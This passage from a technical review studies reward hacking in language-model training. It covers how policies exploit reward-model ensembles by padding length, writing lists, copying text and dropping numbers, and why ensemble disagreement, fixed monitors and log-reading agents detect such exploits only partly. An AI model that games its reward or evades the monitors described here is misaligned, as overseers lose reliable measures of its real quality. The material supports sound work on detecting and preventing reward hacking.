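| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 33.5 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL scored close to training on true labels on all three models, but another result in the paper casts doubt on the smaller differences. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the proof check failed, and report that this scored 34.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41.4 for plain voting. The two rewards are identical under the paper's formula, because both reward the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds. The seven-point gap must therefore come from variation between runs or from details of the set-up, and either could also account for gains of one to three points.

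The proof check is also imperfect. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language model judge. Lean rarely makes mistakes, but the translation can misstate the problem.

Even so, a proof check can reject a unanimous answer, which no count of votes can do. A policy that answered 0 to everything would earn a reward only where 0 was correct or the translation was faulty. But the check would have to be in place before the policy settled into giving the same answer every time. In a unanimous group there are no other answers to reward, and the penalty formula assigns every rollout exactly 0, so training would not push the policy to change.

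## Using disagreement among reward models

A proof check works only where a program can verify the answer. For summaries, advice and conversation, developers usually train against a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score outputs. A single score doesn't show how reliable it is, so one remedy is to score the same output with several reward models. A wide spread in their scores is a sign that the policy has reached outputs where the scores are unreliable, as with the ensembles that flag unfamiliar states.

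This differs from agreement among rollouts, where one policy gives many answers. Here many models score one answer.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ into one reward:

- The mean, $\bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i$.
- The minimum, $\min_i R_i$, which they call worst-case optimisation.
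- The mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\bar R - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, −0.4 | 1.50 | −0.40 | 1.04 |
| Response B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

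The mean ranks A higher, while the other two, more cautious rules rank B higher. The cautious rules are right if four of the models overrate A because of the same flaw, but they reject the better response if the fifth model is simply wrong about A. Taking the minimum prevents overrating as long as at least one model scores the response correctly, but it makes the reward depend on whichever model gives the lowest score.

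Reward model scores need a common baseline before they can be compared. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, and the standard training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores. A model could add 3 to its score for every response to a given prompt and fit the data equally well. The spread would then look large even if all the models ranked the responses identically, and the minimum would never come from that model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a small training penalty that pulls the scores of each pair towards a sum of zero. In a GRPO run, a developer can get a similar result by subtracting each model's group average from its scores before comparing them.

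### The gold-reward set-up

To test whether an ensemble prevents reward hacking, researchers need to know the true quality of each output, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, an approach most later studies copied. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

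They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

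$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 2.5 for $n = 32$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. If the gold score peaked at 32 samples, the formula would therefore put it back at its starting level at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

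The fall is informative about the kind of error involved. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting on the proxy would then partly select for noise, and the expected gold gain would be only a fraction

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

of the proxy gain. That would make progress slower but never reverse it. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies must have had errors of another kind, such as features that earn a high score in unusual outputs without improving them.

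Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and found that a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits well, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%, so collecting more labels reduces the problem only slowly.

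### What ensembles prevented

Coste and colleagues used this set-up to test the three combination rules. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters. The ensemble was five proxies trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the starting weights of the final scoring layer. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to roughly match how often human raters disagree.

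In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules ended with a higher gold score than the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single proxy, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance a lot.

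These results are encouraging, but the set-up favors ensembles. The gold model is another neural network, and randomly flipped labels produce errors that differ between proxies. Human preference data also contains systematic biases, which every proxy would learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks, which were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. They used human preference data for the first two. They pre-trained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

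The reward models agreed much less on outputs that one of them had selected. When two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models from the same pre-training run as the one making the selection also rated its choices more highly than models from other runs did. Pre-training seems to determine many of the features a reward model can use, so fine-tuning with a new seed leaves most of the errors in place.

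The researchers therefore compared ensembles of five that differed in pre-training with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. For best-of-n sampling on the Reddit summaries, with the largest proxies and the mean rule, a still larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's at these rates:

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
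| Five models, different fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pre-training | 90.0% |

Combining reward models with different pre-training more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. How their scores were combined usually mattered less. Under reinforcement learning, single reward models were the most prone to explicit reward hacking, and ensembles with different pre-training were the least prone. However, the judge in these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. PaLM 2, a second judge that was not trained on that data, revealed more hacking.

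### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' outputs that the ensembles had failed to prevent, even with different pre-training. They found five:

- The assistant wrote lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had a list format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
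- The same summaries copied more, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which avoids getting one wrong.

The policies trained on individual ensemble members developed similar habits. For length and copying, the preference data leaned slightly in the same direction, and training exaggerated this. All the members had learned that slightly longer summaries are better and extended the rule to lengths they had never seen. Disagreement stays low in such a case because the members extrapolate in the same way.

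Using reward models from different families does not guarantee protection either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school maths problems without an answer key. The policy itself and three frozen models, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, judged whether each solution was right. The reward was their average log probability of answering "Yes". It rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and true accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

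### How closely disagreement tracks error

Before the two 2023 studies, Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members predicts the ensemble's errors, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its probabilities as the truth. Then they trained ensembles on labels sampled from that model. Each member was trained on its own random half of the data, at double weight. For every pair of summaries, they compared the variance among members with the ensemble's error.

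The Spearman correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, so the problem was the spread among its members' predictions. Using disagreement to choose which pairs to label also worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pre-trained model, and the experiments with separate pre-training later supported this.

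Disagreement between reward models may be more strongly related to quality on unusual outputs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) compared two reward models trained with different seeds. The correlation between their disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses, which is almost no relationship, but −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to attack the first model.

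The second figure probably makes disagreement look more useful than it is. The attacking policy earned reward for responses that the first model scored high and the second scored low, so when the models disagreed, the second had usually given the lower score. Because that score partly tracks quality, some of the correlation comes from how the sample was produced. The method would also miss any response that both models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

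### Two separate components of error

A covariance analysis from August 2026 explains why disagreement can be such a poor guide. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that reward model $j$ gives to response $a$ as

$$r_j(a) = q(a) + e_j(a)$$

where $q$ is the true quality and $e_j$ the model's error. (They also allow each model a constant offset per prompt, which I leave out here by assuming centred scores.) Suppose each of $J$ models has errors with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$.

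The ensemble's error is the average $\bar e$. Its variance adds up $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, each divided by $J^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho(J-1)}{J}\right)$$

Disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. True quality is the same for every model, so it cancels, and $D$ depends only on the errors. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the average squared distance from it. Taking expectations gives $\sigma^2 = \text{Var}(\bar e) + \mathbb{E}[D]$, and therefore

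$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\frac{J-1}{J}$$

With five models and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the two quantities are:

| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the ensemble's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

At $\rho = 0.8$, the models disagree very little and the ensemble is hardly better than one model. At $\rho = 0$, they disagree five times as much and the ensemble's error variance is about a quarter as large. So if $\sigma^2$ stays fixed, more disagreement means less risk, although it is usually read as a sign of more risk. Adding models doesn't solve this, because it can't reduce the error variance below $\rho\sigma^2$.

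The usual reading of disagreement works when $\sigma^2$ changes. Suppose $\rho$ stays at 0.5 and the policy moves to outputs where every model's error variance is 4 instead of 1. The ensemble's error variance rises from 0.6 to 2.4 and disagreement rises from 0.4 to 1.6, so the higher disagreement correctly indicates larger error. This could explain the contrast in Bukharin and colleagues' results, since ordinary responses probably differ little in how hard they are to score, while attacks differ a lot. A developer who monitors disagreement implicitly assumes that the models' errors will grow without becoming more correlated.

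Optimisation makes the remaining error matter more because it searches for it. If a policy draws $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement of its quality is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

for errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, where $v$ is the variance of $\bar e$ in the normal case. For $K = 32$, this limit is 2.41 at $\rho = 0.8$ and 1.18 at $\rho = 0$. The result covers selection from a fixed number of candidates. It does not cover full reinforcement learning, where the policy can move to outputs on which the assumptions about the errors fail.

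### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A developer might hope to estimate the shared part of the error by analysing the scores more cleverly. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without outside information or further assumptions. The argument takes four steps:

1. Take any quantity $h(a)$ that varies between responses and averages zero over them, such as a bonus for lists.
2. Imagine a second world in which true quality is $q(a) + h(a)$ and every model's error is $e_j(a) - h(a)$.
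3. Each score in the second world is $q + h + e_j - h = q + e_j$, exactly as before.
4. Every statistic computed from the scores is therefore the same in both worlds, including the mean, the disagreement and the correlations between models. But the ensemble's error is $\bar e$ in one world and $\bar e - h$ in the other.

For example, suppose three reward models score a response with a list at 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a plain response at −1.1, −0.9 and −1.0. Two explanations fit these scores equally well. The list may be better by 2 points and the models nearly perfect, or the plain response may be better by 2 points, with all three models overrating the list by 2 and underrating the plain response by 2.

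The proof resembles Moya and colleagues' result that a training record can look the same whether accepted answers are correct or hacked. The proof applies to any number of reward models, including models from different companies. Variety among the models can make a shared error less plausible, but judging this depends on knowing how developers built them.

### Two outside measures of quality

A developer can avoid this problem by measuring quality independently of the ensemble, but an imperfect measure adds its own error. Suppose the developer uses a stronger judge whose rating is $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the judge's error, with variance $\tau^2$. Subtracting this rating from the ensemble's average score leaves $\bar e - \eta$. If $\eta$ is uncorrelated with $\bar e$, the variance of the difference is $\text{Var}(\bar e) + \tau^2$. The judge's error shifts every model's apparent error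 by the same amount, so it looks exactly like an error the models share.

Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two outside measures, or anchors, whose errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. Instead of a variance, the developer computes the covariance of the two differences:

$$\text{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\; \bar e - \eta_2) = \text{Var}(\bar e)$$

All the other terms are covariances between independent quantities, so they are zero. In a simulation with four models and a true value of 0.625, using one anchor gave estimates of 0.87, 1.12 and 1.63 when the anchor's noise variance was 0.25, 0.5 and 1, respectively. With two anchors, the estimates stayed between 0.622 and 0.623.

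Independent anchors are hard to find. If both anchors have the same bias as the ensemble, so that $\eta_1 = \eta_2 = \bar e$, both differences are zero and so is the estimated error, however large the true error is. Two more reward models trained on similar data are therefore poor anchors, because they could share the ensemble's bias. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a separate learned judge.

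### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on real data, using five public reward models from three families. In the first test, two small language models each wrote up to 32 responses per prompt, and a held-out Llama-based reward model stood in for true quality. A panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement of the selected response's quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but it narrowed the quality gap between the selected response and the best available one by only 10% and 16%.

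The figure of 1.5 is probably too low, by the paper's own argument. The figure relies on a single anchor, and noise in that anchor makes the models' errors look more correlated than they are. Each panel size also used one particular set of models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of models from the effect of which models were chosen.

A second test fixed both problems by using exact answers to GSM8K problems as the measure of quality and trying every combination of the five models. On 120 test problems, the rules chose a correct solution this often from 32 candidates:

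| Rule | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariance | 13 |

About 44 of the 120 problems had at least one correct candidate, so every rule missed most of the available successes. The mean and the other ensemble rules differed by only one problem. Using all five reward models raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points over the average for a single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). This is modest evidence that averaging helps, but there is no evidence here that penalising disagreement adds anything. However, the language model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of items, so the test might have missed a real difference.

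Suitable anchors were also hard to find. Two learned judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of them must be a bad measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the ensemble's error from two anchors. With 80 pairs of maths solutions, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the limit was no tighter than the range of the scale. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs. For now, the method is therefore more useful for thinking about the problem than as a routine check.

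### Reward distributions

In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, proposed replacing each single score with a probability distribution $p(r)$ over the possible reward. The policy still needs one number to train on. To get a cautious one, they imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution towards low rewards but pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original. The worst result the adversary can produce is

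$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The three combination rules follow from this formula. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing anything, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

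Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and two score it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.64.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the variance penalty gives a reward too far below the lowest score from any member to make sense as a worst case. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the run's KL penalty, so that $\lambda$ no longer needs tuning. That looks risky with small coefficients. The value of 0.01 in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs would imply $\lambda = 50$, whereas $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best in their best-of-n experiments. The proposal also allows a different multiple of the coefficient, but the developer would then have to tune that multiple.

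The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. For normally distributed scores, an estimate from five models has a relative standard error of 71%, so if the true variance is 1, the estimate could easily be 0.3 or 1.7. A developer should average disagreement over many outputs before interpreting a change.

If every member's score rises by $c$, then $\tilde r$ also rises by exactly $c$, whatever the value of $\beta$. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty therefore do not reduce an error that all members share equally.

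### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Running five reward models during training takes a lot of memory and computation. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one. A reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers $e$, called an embedding, and its last layer converts that to a score. The uncertainty is proportional to

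$$\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the embeddings of the training responses, and $\lambda$ is here a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, $\lambda = 1$, and 99 training responses all have the embedding $(1, 0)$. Then $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response at $(1, 0)$ has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, and one at $(0, 1)$ has an uncertainty of 1. The estimate thus measures how unfamiliar a response is to the reward model.

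In a gold-reward test with a 7-billion-parameter proxy, this uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened during PPO. The spread among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on Reddit summaries, where it did not rise steadily. Using five of the smaller models did not fix this. Comparing one 7-billion-parameter model with three 3-billion-parameter models is fair on computing resources because the total sizes are similar, but the better tracking could come from the larger reward model rather than the method.

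Hahami and colleagues favour a similar method, which treats the last layer's weights as uncertain and produces a normal distribution over the reward in a single pass. Both methods could in principle flag an unfamiliar output even when every member of an ensemble would agree on its reward. But they depend on what the embedding represents. If the reward model never learned to distinguish padding from useful detail, they may not flag a padded response as unfamiliar.

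### When disagreement is evidence

A rise in disagreement among reward models is worth acting on if the developer has centred the scores within each prompt and compares their spread with the spread on the starting policy's outputs. Disagreement is most informative when the reward models were pre-trained separately. In Eisenstein and colleagues' runs on Reddit summaries, the rank correlation between reward models fell as training went on, and was lowest between models with different pre-training. A rise in disagreement suggests that the policy has moved to outputs whose quality the preference data doesn't determine, but it doesn't show whether those outputs are bad.

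Low disagreement is much weaker evidence that a run is sound than high disagreement is that it is hacked. Suppose a developer thinks a run is equally likely to be hacked or sound, that half of all hacks raise the spread, and that 10% of sound runs do too. A rise then increases the probability of hacking from 50% to 83%, while no rise lowers it only to 36%. If just one hack in ten raises the spread, neither result changes the probability. The developer has to estimate that fraction from experience with earlier hacks, since the identification proof shows that it can't be learned from the scores.

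Low disagreement is even weaker evidence of real competence if the training reward already includes a penalty for disagreement. Training then favors outputs on which the reward models agree, including those that all of them overrate. Keeping one reward model out of training avoids part of this problem, though the held-out model can still share the others' errors.

Disagreement is also of little use when the grader is a program. Several copies of the weak grader from the train puzzle would all accept the lister's answers, so the spread in their scores would be zero.

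When reward models share an error, tracking simple features of the policy's outputs may reveal it better than adding more models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' runs, the share of assistant responses with lists and the average length of Reddit summaries moved far from their values in the preference data, and the share of news summaries containing numbers fell rapidly. A developer can log these statistics without knowing the true reward, but has to think of which features to track first.

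## Setting and testing an alarm for reward hacking

The share of responses with lists is one statistic a developer could watch during training. Reward variance, entropy and disagreement are others. Any of them can serve as an alarm once the developer has decided how large a change would justify stopping the run. Let $x_t$ be the statistic at step $t$. The baseline is its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at that step in healthy runs. The alarm goes off when

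$$\frac{x_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t} > c$$

where $c$ is the threshold. For a statistic that hacking should lower, the developer reverses the sign.

The detection rate is the share of hacked runs in which the alarm goes off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs in which it does. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the fall in true quality. An alarm that goes off after that fall is of little use, even if it detects every hack.

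A higher threshold reduces false alarms but shortens the lead time. Suppose hacking makes the statistic drift upwards by 0.05 standard deviations per step. The statistic reaches a threshold of 2.33 after about 47 steps and a threshold of 4.05 after 81. If true quality starts to fall after 60 steps, the alarm comes 13 steps before the decline with the lower threshold and 21 steps after it with the higher one.

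### False alarms over a long run

For a normally distributed statistic, a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step. A healthy run of 2,000 steps would then have 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 false alarms on average, and almost certainly at least one. Watching five such statistics would give about 100. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the run at 5%, the chance per step has to be about 0.0026%, which requires a threshold of 4.05.

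A developer can instead require the statistic to stay above the threshold for several steps in a row. If steps were independent, the chance of a false alarm from three in a row would be one in a million. The actual chance is much higher because the policy changes only slightly from one step to the next, so whatever pushed the statistic up is usually still there. Smoothing raises it further, because two consecutive five-step averages share four of their five values.

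Suppose the statistic is still above the threshold on 1% of steps, but each time it is above, it has a 70% chance of staying above at the next step. The 20 steps above the threshold then form about 6 separate episodes, and $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of these last at least three steps.

| Steps required in a row | False alarms in 2,000 independent steps | False alarms with 70% persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 |
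| 3 | 0.002 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.0000002 | 1.4 |

Requiring three steps therefore removes only about half of the false alarms in this example, and it costs two steps of lead time.

### Clean reference runs

The baseline has to come from runs with the same settings but no hacking. The first few steps of the current run are a poor substitute because healthy training also changes most of these statistics. For example, entropy usually falls steeply at the start, so a low-entropy alarm with a baseline from the first 20 steps would go off in nearly every run.

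Clean runs are also the only way to measure the false-alarm rate. Counting runs is safer than counting steps, because steps within a run are closely related. If an alarm stays silent in five clean runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. It takes 59 silent runs to bring that limit down to 5%. Few developers can afford this many full-size runs, so the estimate will probably come from smaller models and may not carry over.

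Even if no alarm went off, someone has to read a run's outputs, or score them with a grader that the exploit doesn't work on, before the run counts as clean.

### CHERRL

To measure detection and lead time, researchers need hacked runs in which they know when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each response against written criteria. CHERRL adds a known bias to the judge's score:

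$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary judge's score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a blessing-like tone, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight settings, each pairing one feature with either instruction-following tasks or medical questions.

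Two curves define the onset. The first is the average gap between the proxy and clean scores. Each response that earns the bonus gains exactly 0.5, so the gap is half the share of such responses. The second is the share of high-scoring responses that contain the shortcut, according to a text-matching rule. After smoothing both curves over five steps, Wang and colleagues look for the first step at which the gap is at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the shortcut share is at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. The onset is the step found most often across the 12 threshold pairs.

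The two curves are less independent than they appear. A response counts as high-scoring if its proxy score is at least 0.99. A response that gets the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, so the second curve tends to be high whenever the first is.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. The table also gives the estimates of two detectors that had no access to the clean scores.

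| Task | Planted bias | Onset | Range over the 12 pairs | Log-reading agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | missed |
| Medical | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | missed |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | missed |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

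No hacking appeared with the tone bias on instructions or the format bias on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy did not discover the rewarded behaviour in those settings because it was too rare. A flawed grader therefore does not always produce hacking within a given number of steps.

The researchers also looked for an early sign of when each exploit would take off. In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they measured whether responses with the rewarded feature were more likely than others to do the task well. Hacking started earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good responses. The rank correlation between this odds ratio and the onset was −0.83, but it comes from only six runs, and calculating the odds ratio requires the clean score. The onset also depended on the size of the bonus. For the word bias on medical questions, raising the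 bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70.

Reward hacking damaged the models' actual performance in most cases. On IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7%, the model trained without a bias scored 33.3%, and the three hacked models scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. On the medical benchmark, only the model from the self-praise run scored below the untrained model.

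### How the detectors compared

The log-reading agent is a language model with tools for sampling responses from any training step, counting phrases and running its own code. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at several steps, and narrows down the step where it started to spread. In the run with the word bias on instructions, for example, it found that the policy was using "empower" and related phrases more and more.

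The fixed monitor uses the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus, but reads three samples, including their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. It missed three of the six hacked runs. With the reward added to its input, it still missed three, and its total error on the others rose from 217 steps to 300.

The agent found all six, with a total error of 120 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range of plausible onsets because the shortcut spread so gradually. A general coding assistant with the same model and access to the same files also found all six, with a total error of 198 steps. The advantage over the fixed monitor therefore seems to come mainly from comparing steps with one another. This makes sense for exploits such as starting to end every response with an offer of more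 help, which looks normal in any single response.

These results are less informative about how the agent would work as a live alarm. It read each log after the run had ended, so it could use late responses, where the shortcut was obvious, to work out what to look for in earlier ones. Wang and colleagues also scored the detectors only on the six hacked runs, which gives no false-alarm rate. The two settings without hacking would have been a natural first test. The fixed monitor estimated an onset of 332 for a run whose onset was 478, which suggests that false alarms would be a problem for that monitor at least.

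The onset also marks when the shortcut spreads, which may not be when quality falls. The errors in the table therefore measure how accurately a detector identifies when the shortcut spreads, not how much warning it gives before quality falls.

### Reward statistics in image generation

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) tested simpler statistics in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* and found no reliable pattern. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo against four reward models at once. Two of these, CLIP and ICT, score how well an image matches its prompt, and the other two, HPS and HP, predict human preferences. Human experts judged that reward hacking caused by HPS began at step 200. The hacking produced over-saturated colours and vertical stripes.

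The researchers generated 50 images for one prompt at each of five checkpoints and calculated the mean, standard deviation and KL divergence of each reward. There is a separate KL value for each reward, so it presumably compares distributions of scores and is not the policy's KL divergence from a reference model. Some of the results were:

| Statistic | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
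|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HPS score | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| Mean CLIP score | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.159 |
| Standard deviation of CLIP score | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| KL divergence, HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| KL divergence, CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |

Neither the means nor the standard deviations show a break at step 200. The experts blamed HPS for the hacking, but the HPS score fell on this prompt, so the usual pattern of a rising proxy and falling quality doesn't apply. KL divergence jumped at step 200 for all four rewards, so it could not identify the faulty one. It dropped back at step 300, while the hacking continued.

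Differences between prompts added further noise to the logged average. At step 300, the mean CLIP score was 0.14 on one prompt and 0.30 on another, a larger difference than the whole change over 400 steps in the table. Each training step samples new prompts, so the average changes even if the policy doesn't. A developer could remove this noise by generating images for the same prompts at every check.

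The test is too small to rule out a working alarm based on these statistics. It tracked one prompt over five checkpoints and had no clean training run for comparison. But it is good evidence that the warning signs are not obvious to someone looking at the log.

### Why variance warned of collapse but not of hacking

In the RAGEN experiments, reward variance fell up to 50 steps before collapse. Collapse and reward hacking probably affect variance differently. In a collapse, the policy settles into repetitive outputs, so the rewards in a group become equal and their variance falls.

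An exploit has no such fixed effect. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the reward of a share $s$ of the rollouts, regardless of their quality. It then adds

$$0.25\,s(1-s)$$

to the variance. This is 0.034 when 16% of rollouts use the exploit, 0.0625 when half do, and zero when all do. Variance rises as the exploit spreads and falls as it takes over. It does the same when a policy learns to solve a problem, so neither direction is a sign of hacking in particular.

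The two alarms also detect different problems. A collapse shows up in the reward, so researchers can eventually check the warning against the log, but hacking lowers a quality that the log doesn't record.

Timing could also explain some of the difference. RAGEN recorded variance at every step, while the image checkpoints were 100 steps apart, so a 50-step warning could have fallen entirely between two of them. The standard deviation of the CLIP score fell by a quarter between steps 200 and 300, but the hacking had already started by then.

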